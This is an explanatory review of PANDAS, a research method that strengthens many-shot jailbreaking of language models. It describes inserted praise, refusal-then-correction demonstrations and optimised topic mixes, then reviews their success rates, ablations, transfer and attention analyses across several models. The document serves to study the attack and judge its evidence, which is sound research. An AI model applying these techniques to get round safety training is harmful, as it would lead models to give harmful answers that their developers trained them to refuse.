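# PANDAS: strengthening many-shot jailbreaking with affirmations, negative demonstrations and adaptive sampling

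## Many-shot jailbreaking and the three changes PANDAS makes

PANDAS is a method for jailbreaking large language models, which means getting them to answer harmful requests that their developers trained them to refuse. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) proposed it as an improvement on an earlier attack called many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ), and presented it as a spotlight poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. It is named after the three changes it makes to MSJ, which are positive affirmation (PA), negative demonstration (ND) and adaptive sampling (AS). All three change the text of the prompt but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

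### Background

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. By April 2024 some held a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the AI company Anthropic's plain-language account of its research on the attack.

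Long context windows are useful partly because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If the prompt contains a few labelled film reviews, for example, the model will usually label the next one in the same way. A long window can hold hundreds of such examples.

Developers first train a model to continue text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain categories of request, typically by fine-tuning it on human preferences or on feedback from another AI system. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and the model can usually still produce the text it declines to write. An attacker who attempts a jailbreak is looking for a prompt that gets the model to produce that text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt in place of a forbidden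 one, in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found such a prompt in the long context window. The attacker writes an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, puts the real harmful request at the end, and sends the whole thing as a single prompt. Each invented question-and-answer pair is a demonstration, or shot, and the request at the end is the target prompt. If x is the target prompt and n the number of shots, the attack replaces x with

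x′ = [d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, x], where each d = [q, a],

with q a harmful question, a an answer that complies with it, and the brackets standing for text joined end to end. Other researchers had already tried this with a handful of shots, typically about eight. Anil and colleagues went up to 256. They generated the demonstrations with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had received no harmlessness training, and they shuffled the order. The plain version of the attack needs access through a programming interface, because chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history.

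On Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, the attack failed completely at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. The harmful requests concerned violent or hateful material, deception, discrimination and regulated content. The share of harmful replies was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The team also gave several models yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and about 128 shots were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful pattern. The models are now old and these figures are dated, but researchers have stayed more interested in how the attack's success changes with the number of shots.

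That shape is a power law. Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a harmful reply, so that a lower number means a more successful attack, and fitted

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as shots accumulate, and K is the floor it approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, K is zero and the left-hand side is 4 at 16 shots. The probability of the reply is then about 2%. Each quadrupling of the shots halves the left-hand side, so the probability rises to about 14% at 64 shots and 37% at 256. An attack that rarely works in a short prompt can therefore work much more often in a longer one. In these experiments, fine-tuning for safety lowered the chance of a harmful reply at zero shots but did not reduce α, so the attacker just needed a longer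 prompt.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they gave models many examples of harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. They took this as some evidence that MSJ and in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is only suggestive, since different processes can follow similar curves. Extra shots also do not always raise the success rate. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found ranges in which adding shots lowered it on open models.

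Later work has tried to say what the mechanism is. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as a reader weighing hypotheses about which task it faces. In the simplest case there are two hypotheses, and after n examples the odds between them are

(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(kn),

where ρ⁺/ρ⁻ is the odds before any example, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that an example has under each hypothesis, and k measures how efficiently the model learns from one example. Take "this assistant complies with harmful requests" as the first hypothesis, give it starting odds of one in a million, and let each shot double them. Twenty shots bring the odds to about even. If further safety training cuts the starting odds by another factor of a thousand, the attacker needs ten more shots. Arora and colleagues report something close to this in a real model: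 when they compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, alignment had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour and left its learnability from examples intact. On small models trained on synthetic data, their formula also predicted the rest of a learning curve from its first 5% better than the power law did, though the two fitted complete curves about equally well.

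In a more recent paper, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the attack as temporary fine-tuning. They tracked the model's internal representation of a fixed harmful question as the number of shots grew. The representation sat among those of harmful prompts with one shot, moved progressively closer to those of harmless prompts at 2, 4 and 8 shots, and was among them at 16. They relate this drift mathematically to the effect of training on the same harmful pairs, but only as a first-order approximation that assumes small steps.

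The accounts differ on what each shot does, but they may be compatible. Under any of them, an attacker could gain by making each shot more effective without adding shots, and PANDAS tries to do this.

### Positive affirmation

PA inserts a short expression of thanks or praise, in the user's voice, after a demonstration and before the next question. The invented user now appears to be pleased that the assistant complied. With x⁺ for the inserted phrase, the prompt becomes

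x′ = [d₁, …, dₘ, x⁺, dₘ₊₁, …, dₙ, x],

where m marks the demonstration that the phrase follows. If m equals n, the praise comes directly before the target prompt. The formula shows a single insertion, but an attacker can repeat it at several places.

Ma and colleagues derive the idea from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei and colleagues observed that a safety-trained model has learned several objectives that can conflict, a weakness they called competing objectives. A prompt exploits this weakness by forcing the model to choose between a harmful answer and a response that the rest of training penalises heavily. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be very unlikely text. Another sets rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. They checked that the effect depended on the content of these instructions. Replacing the agreeable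 phrase with a neutral greeting removed the behaviour they had observed, and when they inverted the rules to invite an apology, no prompt in their dataset produced restricted behaviour.

These attacks create the conflict through explicit instructions, whereas Ma and colleagues argue that MSJ creates it implicitly. A long run of complied-with requests establishes a pattern of instruction-following, which a refusal at the end would break. In their account, the pressure to continue the pattern grows with the number of shots, until at some point it outweighs the pressure to avoid a harmful answer. More shots would increase this pressure further, but context and memory limit how many can be used. They expected praise, which adds only a few words, to strengthen the pattern at the same number of shots.

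Earlier work by Anil and colleagues gave reason to expect this to work. They applied a competing-objectives attack to every demonstration in MSJ, and the combination raised the probability of a harmful reply at every length they tested. PA is milder, since it contains no instruction to the model, yet it accounts for most of PANDAS's gain on Llama-3.1-8B.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. "Cost" here refers loosely to penalties during training, and the main evidence Ma and colleagues offer for it is that MSJ improves with more shots, which the Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts also predict. *Jailbroken* also describes a second weakness, mismatched generalization, in which a sufficiently unusual prompt can fall outside safety training because that training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of training. A dialogue of 256 harmful exchanges,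 each politely acknowledged, could be such a prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) emphasizes this second weakness and hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination because the combination is further from anything in safety training. PANDAS also combines techniques, so competing objectives are only one possible explanation for its effect.

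### Negative demonstration

ND changes the inside of a demonstration. In an ordinary shot the assistant answers the harmful question at once. In a negative demonstration it first refuses, the user then objects that the reply was inadequate and asks for another attempt, and the assistant gives the harmful answer after all:

[q, a] becomes [q, refusal, correction, a].

Writing g(dₘ) for a demonstration changed in this way, the whole prompt is

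x′ = [d₁, …, g(dₘ), …, dₙ, x].

The harmful question and answer don't change, and the number of demonstrations stays at n. PANDAS draws the refusal and the correction, like the praise in PA, at random from a short fixed list of phrases.

This idea comes from in-context learning on harmless tasks. Most prompts there contain only correct examples, but some researchers had included mistakes and their corrections. In *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) had a model make errors on a few worked examples, explain each error by comparing it with the right answer, and condense the explanations into general principles, which they then added to the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, rose from 72.05% to as much as 79.55%. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) used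 low-rated human replies, or a model's own unguided replies, as examples of what to avoid, and got better results than with standard prompts of similar length. Ma and colleagues reasoned that a model could likewise learn to avoid refusals by seeing a refusal that the user corrects.

The analogy is loose in two ways. First, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is actually wrong, and the rest of the model's training supports the correction. In a negative demonstration, however, the supposed mistake is the response that safety training rewards, so the correction has to work against that training. Second, Ma and colleagues attack open models, but Zhang and colleagues reported no improvement over ordinary prompting in preliminary tests on open-source models, which wrote useful principles and then did not follow them.

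ND's correction only signals that the refusal was unsatisfactory and does not ask for principles, so it is closer to the method in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, which appeared in the same year as PANDAS. In that study, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed seven models eight mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer beside the right one. They compared this with prompts that also explained the error and with prompts that held only right answers. The pairs without explanations did best on average, but the advantage varied a good deal by task. One model, Command R, became much better at judging whether an answer to a school mathematics problem was correct (a score of 64.2, against 50.5 with right answers only) but slightly worse at solving new problems of the same kind (60.5% against 63.1%). A jailbreak needs the model to answer a new question, so the second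 result is more relevant, and it gives no strong reason to expect a large effect from ND. On Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of ND by itself was indeed small.

### Adaptive sampling

AS changes which demonstrations go into the prompt, but not their wording. An attacker using MSJ draws demonstrations from a pool that covers several harmful topics, and Anil and colleagues had found that variety helps. When their target prompts concerned deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, while demonstrations from every category except deception did as well as the standard mix. They sampled each topic with equal probability. Ma and colleagues asked whether some topics help more than others, and whether this depends on the target prompt's topic.

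Their pool has 12 topics. A mix is a list of 12 probabilities,

z = (z₁, …, z₁₂), with every zᵢ between 0 and 1 and all of them adding up to 1,

and they treat the attack as a function B that takes a mix z and returns a success rate r. The aim is to find the z with the highest r for each topic of target prompt.

For example, if a 64-shot prompt draws from three topics with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it will contain on average about 32, 19 and 13 demonstrations from them, compared with about 21 each under a uniform mix. The counts vary from prompt to prompt, and the first topic will typically supply between 28 and 36.

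The only way to find the success rate of a given mix is to build prompts from it, send them to the model and count the successes. In optimization terms, B is a black box, and evaluating it is slow when every prompt contains dozens or hundreds of shots. With 12 topics, a fine grid would have too many mixes to test.

Bayesian optimization is a standard method for such problems. As Frazier (2018) describes it in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, the search starts with a few trials and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried input, the statistical model predicts the outcome and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function uses both to score how worthwhile it would be to try each input next. Inputs score well if the predicted outcome is high, because they may be near the best, or if the uncertainty is large, because trying them would provide the most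 information. The search tries the top-scoring input, updates the statistical model with the result and repeats until the budget runs out.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar outcomes, although *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists random forests and Bayesian neural networks as other popular choices. Frazier names probabilities that add up to 1 as a typical search space, and considers Bayesian optimization best suited to continuous problems with at most a few hundred trials and fewer than about 20 dimensions, a limit that the twelve topics fall well within.

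Ma and colleagues start the search from the uniform mix, so the result should be at least comparable to ordinary MSJ, and run it separately for each model they attack. To save time, they score each trial by the opening of the model's reply, a proxy for success, instead of generating the full answer or consulting a judge. The scores are also noisy because two prompts from the same mix contain different demonstrations, so a mix can come out ahead partly by luck. The mixes they found for Llama-3.1-8B still drew on several topics, consistent with the earlier finding about variety, but drew more heavily on a few of them.

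This makes AS the most computationally demanding part of PANDAS. An attacker can add praise or a corrected refusal to a prompt without extra computation, but tuning the mix takes many trial attacks for every combination of model and target topic. Choosing demonstrations more carefully may also help less in a very long prompt. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared relevant examples with randomly chosen ones on harmless classification tasks. On a set of banking queries, the relevant examples did better by 51.5 percentage points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Kim and colleagues found that the topic of the demonstrations had limited influence on many-shot attacks.

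### Why the search ignores order

A mix sets how many demonstrations come from each topic but not their order. If order mattered greatly, the same mix would succeed or fail depending on the shuffle, and the scores in the search would be a poor measure of the mix. This was a concern because earlier work on in-context learning showed that the order of a few examples can change a model's answers considerably.

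Ma and colleagues therefore took 20 MSJ prompts that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, shuffled the demonstrations in each, and attacked again. The table gives the success rate after shuffling as ASR-L, the attack success rate when a safety-classifier model judges the replies. GLM-4-9B is another open model of similar size.

| Model | Result before shuffling | 64 shots | 128 shots | 256 shots |
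|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Success | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failure | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| GLM-4-9B | Success | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GLM-4-9B | Failure | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most prompts kept their original result, whether success or failure, after the demonstrations were shuffled, more clearly on Llama than on GLM. The groups are so small that a single prompt changes the rate by five points. Ma and colleagues do not report repeating the attacks in their original order, so it is hard to tell how many of the changed results come from the shuffle and how many would have changed anyway. The test supports leaving order out of the search, but it does not show that the mix of demonstrations matters, because the same table would result if some target prompts were easier than others and succeeded with almost any demonstrations.

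Results on harmless tasks partly agree with the test on MSJ prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many of a model's answers as reordering 10 did. But when they sorted the examples by label, accuracy on one dataset fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples. A random shuffle almost never groups examples this way, so the test on MSJ prompts provides little evidence about prompts with their topics in separate blocks.

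The effect of order also depends on the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that order has little influence on classification with many examples, but on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where each example includes worked steps, the spread in results between orders grew as they added examples. The demonstrations in PANDAS are short lists of instructions without worked reasoning, so they are probably closer to the classification case. Bayesian optimization could in principle search over ordered lists of particular demonstrations instead of mixes, but Ma and colleagues leave that to future work.

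## How much the changes raise attack success

Ordinary MSJ already succeeds on many requests, so the value of the three changes depends on how much they raise its success rate. Ma and colleagues compared PANDAS with ordinary MSJ on five open models, using the same number of shots for both, and PANDAS generally succeeded more often. Its lead depends on the model, the benchmark and the demonstrations that both attacks use. On the most-studied model, the lead also shrank considerably between the first version of the paper, in February 2025, and the conference version in June.

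### Models, prompts and baselines

The five models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B have context windows of about 128,000 tokens. The windows of openchat-3.6-8B and OLMo-2-7B hold only about 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, which limits attacks on them to a few dozen shots. All five models came out between May and December 2024, after Anthropic had made many-shot jailbreaking public. Meta had trained Llama-3.1-8B specifically against long-context attacks. Ma and colleagues chose one model size from each of five families because earlier research had found that attack success rates are similar within a family but differ widely between families.

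The target prompts come from two public collections, AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions, and HarmBench, with 400. For tests that needed more computation, Ma and colleagues used AdvBench50, a subset of 50 AdvBench prompts that other researchers had picked to be distinct from one another. HarmBench is easier to attack than AdvBench. A quarter of its prompts concern copyright, and most models comply with those without any attack. In the February version, Llama-3.1-8B with no demonstrations gave a harmful answer to 26% of HarmBench prompts and 0.58% of AdvBench prompts.

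For the conference version, Ma and colleagues also introduced ManyHarm, a set of 2,400 demonstrations, 200 for each of the 12 topics. They generated these with open models that other developers had tuned to be helpful without safety training, and kept the answers short so that more demonstrations would fit in a prompt. They share the set only on request, after reviewing the applicant.

The two baselines for PANDAS are MSJ with demonstrations drawn evenly from all topics, and i-MSJ, which extends a few-shot attack from 2024. For that attack, described in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues inserted into each demonstration the special markers that separate user and assistant turns in a chat model's input. They then searched at random for better demonstrations, swapping one at a time and keeping the swap if it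 made a compliant opening more likely. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with eight shots, a safety classifier judged 0% of attacks successful with plain demonstrations or the search alone, 38% with the markers alone and 96% with both.

Much of that attack's strength therefore comes from markers that suit the target model. In the February version, Ma and colleagues reused the markers that Zheng and colleagues had found for older versions of the same models, and used Llama 2's marker for the rest. This may have made i-MSJ weaker than it could have been. They also tested i-MSJ only on AdvBench50, where each prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points. The February success rates on that dataset for Llama-3.1-8B at 64 shots were 48% for MSJ, 58% for i-MSJ and 74% for PANDAS.

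Ma and colleagues measure success in two ways that Zheng and colleagues had used earlier. For ASR-L, they count the replies that Meta's safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels unsafe. For ASR-R, they count the replies in which a search finds no phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies.

### Results

The table gives selected ASR-L results from the conference version. Shot counts differ between rows, so only the two rates within a row are comparable.

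| Model | Prompts | Shots | MSJ | PANDAS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 64 | 85.19% | 93.46% | 8.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 64 | 75.00% | 84.75% | 9.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AdvBench | 256 | 12.31% | 19.81% | 7.50 |
| GLM-4-9B | HarmBench | 64 | 53.25% | 69.25% | 16.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | AdvBench | 8 | 18.08% | 44.04% | 25.96 |

On AdvBench, PANDAS succeeded on 43 more prompts than MSJ against Llama and 39 more against Qwen. This cut the failures on Llama from 77 to 34, but 417 of the 520 prompts still failed on Qwen, even at 256 shots. The largest gain in the table is for OLMo, whose context window is too short for the attacker to simply add more demonstrations. Ma and colleagues designed the changes for this situation, but one model is weak evidence that they generally help most there.

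More shots did not always help. In the February version, PANDAS's success rate against Llama on AdvBench rose to 74.23% at 64 shots, then fell to 57.69% at 128. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. Models of this size can process long prompts but may retain less of them than larger models do, so the later shots add little. Alternatively, developers may have trained the newer models against MSJ at particular lengths, which would weaken the attack at those lengths.

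Model size alone can't be the reason, because Qwen-2.5-7B is slightly smaller than Llama and its February rate for PANDAS on AdvBench rose at every step, from 4.81% at 8 shots to 16.35% at 128. The training explanation fits Llama better, given what Meta has disclosed about it, but nobody outside Meta knows which prompt lengths the training covered. GLM is harder to explain either way, because its February rate on AdvBench was highest at 8 shots, the shortest attack in the test.

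### Separate effects and the two versions

Ma and colleagues added PA, ND and AS to MSJ one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B to see what each contributes. The table compares the ASR-L results at 64 shots from both versions of the paper.

| Attack | AdvBench, February | AdvBench, conference | HarmBench, February | HarmBench, conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSJ | 45.00% | 85.19% | 43.00% | 75.00% |
| With PA | 52.12% | 93.27% | 50.25% | 79.75% |
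| With ND | 46.92% | 85.96% | 47.75% | 76.25% |
| With AS | 53.27% | 87.12% | 47.25% | 76.25% |
| With all three | 74.23% | 93.46% | 64.25% | 84.75% |

In the conference version, PA accounts for nearly all of the gain on AdvBench. The attack succeeded on 485 of 520 prompts with PA alone and on 486 with all three changes. ND alone added four prompts to MSJ's total, a difference that chance could easily explain, since a rate near 85% on 520 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On HarmBench, the full method gains 9.75 points, which is 5 more than PA alone and more than the 7.25 that the three separate gains add up to. AdvBench may hide a similar effect, because PA alone already succeeds on 93% of its prompts, which leaves little room to improve.

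In the conference version, a few words of praise raise attack success more than the resource-intensive search over topics does, but the February results suggested a different ranking. AS was then the most effective single change on AdvBench, and adding it to PA and ND together raised the rate from 57.31% to 74.23%. A reader of that first version could reasonably have concluded that the search was the core of the method.

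The baseline changed even more, with MSJ's rate on AdvBench rising from 45% to 85%. Plain MSJ in the conference version therefore did better than full PANDAS had in February, and the gain from PANDAS fell from 29 points to 8. Between the versions, Ma and colleagues rebuilt the demonstrations and matched their format to the target prompts. The matching plausibly made MSJ stronger, since a model should copy a pattern more readily when the last question looks like the earlier ones. Some outside evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues, who also gave their demonstrations a uniform format, measured 74.8% for plain MSJ on Llama and AdvBench, much closer to the conference figure than to February's.

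But the new demonstrations differ in content as well as format, and Ma and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two. The rates also did not rise in every setting. OLMo's MSJ success rate on AdvBench at 8 shots rose from 0.96% to 18.08%, while GLM's on HarmBench at 64 shots fell from 68.75% to 53.25%. The fall on GLM must have another cause if format explains the rise on Llama.

The drop in PANDAS's gain on AdvBench from 29 points to 8 also overstates how much its effect weakened. PANDAS can only gain on prompts where MSJ fails, and the stronger baseline left far fewer of these. The share of MSJ's failures that PANDAS removed hardly changed, going from 53% in the February version to 56% in the conference version on AdvBench, and from 37% to 39% on HarmBench. An attacker would still gain more from the better demonstrations, which raised MSJ's success on AdvBench by 40 points,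 than from PANDAS, which added another 8.

### What counts as a success

These rates are not the chance that a single prompt works. Following Zheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues attack each target three times, with freshly drawn demonstrations, and record a success if any of the three attempts succeeds. If each independent try has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%.

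The rule applies equally to MSJ and PANDAS, but it raises both rates and narrows the gap between them as they approach 100%. If all AdvBench prompts were equally hard, the conference rates on Llama would correspond to about 47% per try for MSJ and 60% for PANDAS, a gap of 13 points instead of 8. These are rough estimates, because the prompts vary in difficulty.

Tuning is a greater concern, because it can favour PANDAS. An attacker using PA or ND has to decide which demonstrations to modify, and Ma and colleagues compared four options: the first ones, the last ones, all of them or a random selection. They chose among these using results on AdvBench50, which is part of AdvBench, so they tuned the attack on some of the test data. The resulting bias is probably small, because AdvBench50 makes up less than a tenth of AdvBench, and PANDAS also raised attack success on HarmBench, which includes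 none of AdvBench50.

The search behind AS is more prone to this problem. Ma and colleagues describe no held-out test prompts, so they appear to have tuned AS on the same prompts they used to evaluate it. Some of its gain may come from fitting those prompts, and the gain could be smaller on new requests about the same topics. This hardly affects the conclusion on AdvBench, because PA achieves almost the full gain without AS. It matters more on HarmBench, where the combination clearly beat PA alone.

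The two measures of attack success, ASR-R and ASR-L, disagree sharply on Qwen. In February, at 64 shots on AdvBench, PANDAS raised ASR-R from 42.31% to 80.96% but ASR-L only from 10.58% to 13.08%. Ma and colleagues read the replies and found that Qwen often neither refused nor complied, but wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request. These replies counted as successes under ASR-R because they contained no refusal phrase. On this model, then, PANDAS mostly replaced refusals with harmless text, so ASR-L is the better guide to whether an attacker gets what they want.

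In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned models by setting a small set of weights to zero, then attacked them using an implementation based on that of Ma and colleagues. When they inspected the replies, they found that neither ASR-R nor ASR-L reliably separated the pruned models from the originals. Degenerate or off-topic text counts as a success under ASR-R because it contains no refusal. The classifier behind ASR-L looks for harmful content but doesn't check whether the reply answers the particular request. A many-shot prompt already contains hundreds of harmful answers, so a model that merely repeats parts of them can count as a success.

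The criticism is based on damaged models, so it doesn't show how often intact ones behave this way. Still, it makes one February result look suspicious. On openchat-3.6-8B, the AdvBench rate for PANDAS rose from 73.08% at 32 shots to 99.23% at 64, the longest prompt the model could take before it began to produce gibberish. Some of the responses counted as successes may be fragments of the prompt, but Ma and colleagues do not report checking for this.

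Orgad and colleagues preferred StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how willingly and specifically it answers the request. They tested on HarmBench because PANDAS was "developed and tuned on it". On the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B, the best score in three tries averaged 0.080 with no shots, 0.429 with 64, 0.458 with 128 and 0.425 with 256. Many-shot attacks therefore draw real answers from this model, and the flattening at high shot counts also appears under a stricter measure. These are average scores, not success rates, so they can't be compared with the 75% and 84.75% in the conference version. They also don't include plain MSJ, so they can't show whether the extra successes PANDAS gets over it are real answers.

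### Transfer and proprietary models

An attacker who can't experiment on a model might prepare a prompt on another and hope it transfers. Ma and colleagues tested this among Llama, GLM and Qwen. For each case, they took 20 prompts that had succeeded on one model and sent them to another, at 64, 128 and 256 shots. PANDAS was not consistently better than MSJ. It had the higher ASR-L in eight of the 18 comparisons, MSJ had the higher rate in seven, and three were ties. MSJ prompts did better at every length from GLM to Llama, while PANDAS prompts did better at every length from GLM to Qwen.

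Both kinds of prompt often transferred well, but the rates mostly follow how vulnerable the receiving model is. Between 80% and 100% of the prompts worked on Llama, where MSJ succeeds on most requests anyway. On Qwen, which resists most attacks, between 0% and 20% worked at 64 shots. Ma and colleagues point out that at 64 shots, 70% of the MSJ prompts that had worked on Qwen also worked on GLM, but none of those that had worked on GLM also worked on Qwen. This may be because the few requests that succeed on a resistant model are ones that most models would answer, in which case the result reflects the choice of requests more than any property of the prompts.

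Ma and colleagues did not evaluate proprietary models comprehensively, and cite the cost of sending so many long prompts. Chen and colleagues later ran both attacks on two of them, as well as on Llama and Qwen, while testing a defense. Without any defense, and again by the judgment of Llama-Guard-3, they found these rates:

| Model | HarmBench, MSJ | HarmBench, PANDAS | AdvBench, MSJ | AdvBench, PANDAS |
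|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 44.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

The results on the open models are a useful outside check, and PANDAS is ahead in all four comparisons, by 21 points for Llama on AdvBench. The absolute rates are less reassuring, because plain MSJ reached 43.5% for Qwen on AdvBench here, against 12.31% in the conference version with the same benchmark and classifier. Chen and colleagues label the table as 32 shots, but elsewhere they give the same HarmBench figures for MSJ at 64 shots on Llama and 256 on Qwen, so the prompt lengths for these two models are uncertain. Their description of PANDAS mentions praise and topic sampling but not negative demonstrations.

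On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, the gap almost disappears. The 0.3-point difference on HarmBench is about one prompt in 400. PANDAS strengthens a pattern that the demonstrations must first establish, and 32 shots may be too few to do that in these models. Longer prompts might help, but when Chen and colleagues extended plain MSJ to 256 shots on two other large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, its success rate was only 10.7% and 12.1%. GPT-4o was vulnerable to other attacks. Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a real conversation, succeeded on 46% of the HarmBench prompts, and X-Teaming, in which other AI models plan and adapt the conversation, succeeded on 89.3%.

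## What the attention analysis explains

PA and ND are meant to strengthen the pattern of compliance in the invented dialogue. Higher success rates can't show that this is why they work, so Ma and colleagues also measured how much of a model's attention goes to earlier demonstrations. Both changes increased that share. The result is consistent with their explanation but also with others, and studies by other teams point to causes that this measure does not capture.

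### Attention and the reference score

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. As the model processes a token, it computes a weight for that token and for every token before it, then mixes information from all of them in proportion to the weights. It derives the weights from lists of numbers, a query q for the current token and a key k for each available token. The weight on token t is

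α(t) = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all available tokens. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The model does this in parallel, in units called heads, and again in each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head produces its own attention map, a table with a row and a column for every token. For a 6,000-token prompt, the 1,024 maps hold about 37 billion cells. Because of the memory this takes, Ma and colleagues limited the analysis to 32-shot prompts.

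They first average the maps over all heads and layers into a single map, A, whose rows still add up to 1. Prompts with and without PA differ in length, which rules out a cell-by-cell comparison, so they cut the map into segments, one for each demonstration and one for the target prompt. For two segments i and j, they add up the attention that the tokens of i give to the tokens of j and divide by the length of i:

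S(i,j) = (sum of A over rows in i and columns in j) / (number of tokens in i).

This is the share of its attention that an average token in segment i gives to segment j. The reference score is the share that goes to all earlier segments together:

R(i) = 1 − S(i,i).

If the third segment gives 0.2 of its attention to the first segment, 0.3 to the second and 0.5 to itself, then R(3) is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. R(1) is always zero because nothing comes before the first segment.

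On Llama-3.1-8B, R rose as demonstrations accumulated and levelled off at around 24. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may explain why extra shots help at first and later add little. To test PA, they put a phrase of praise before every question except the first. This raised R from the second demonstration onward, including at the target prompt. For ND, they changed only the first demonstration, and R rose sharply in the segment after the refusal. The difference then faded, though a little remained in later demonstrations. OLMo-2-7B, openchat-3.6-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns. The team left out GLM-4-9B because the software they used does not output its attention scores.

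### What a higher score can show

R would rise with the number of shots even in a model that ignored what the demonstrations said. Suppose that all segments are equally long and that every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Then

R(i) ≈ (i − 1) ln(i/(i − 1)),

which gives 0.69 for the second segment, 0.95 for the tenth and 0.98 for the twenty-fourth. The score climbs and flattens simply because later segments have more text before them. The measured scores on Llama reach only about 0.6, so real attention stays closer to home than this calculation assumes. Still, the rise is not in itself evidence that the model is following a pattern.

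The levelling-off of R also matches the success rates poorly. Against Llama on AdvBench, MSJ's ASR-L kept rising well after R had stopped, from 74.81% at 32 shots to 85.19% at 64, and only then flattened. R explains the differences between models even less well. openchat and Qwen have R scores in roughly the same range, up to about 0.6, yet 32-shot MSJ succeeded on 96.73% of AdvBench prompts against openchat and 3.46% against Qwen.

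The gap between PA and plain MSJ is better evidence. Attention spread evenly over all tokens can't produce it, because lengthening every segment by the same proportion doesn't change the formula's result. But the inserted words might produce it by themselves. An affirmation thanks the model for the answer just given, so its tokens probably give much of their attention to the previous segment, yet they count as part of the segment they open. This matters most at the target prompt, which is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 15-token question gives 0.6 of its attention to earlier segments and an 8-token phrase gives 0.9. The average over all 23 tokens is 0.70, although the question's tokens attend as before.

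A neutral remark about the previous answer might therefore raise R as much as praise does. Ma and colleagues don't report testing one. They also don't intervene on attention, for example by holding attention to the demonstrations at its usual level and checking whether praise still helps.

Part of the sharp rise in attention to earlier segments with negative demonstrations (ND) comes from where the segments begin and end. The first segment ends with the refusal, and the second contains the correction and the harmful answer. The answer's attention to its own question therefore counts as attention to an earlier segment, whereas in plain many-shot jailbreaking it stays within one demonstration. The rise is also out of proportion to ND's small effect on attack success.

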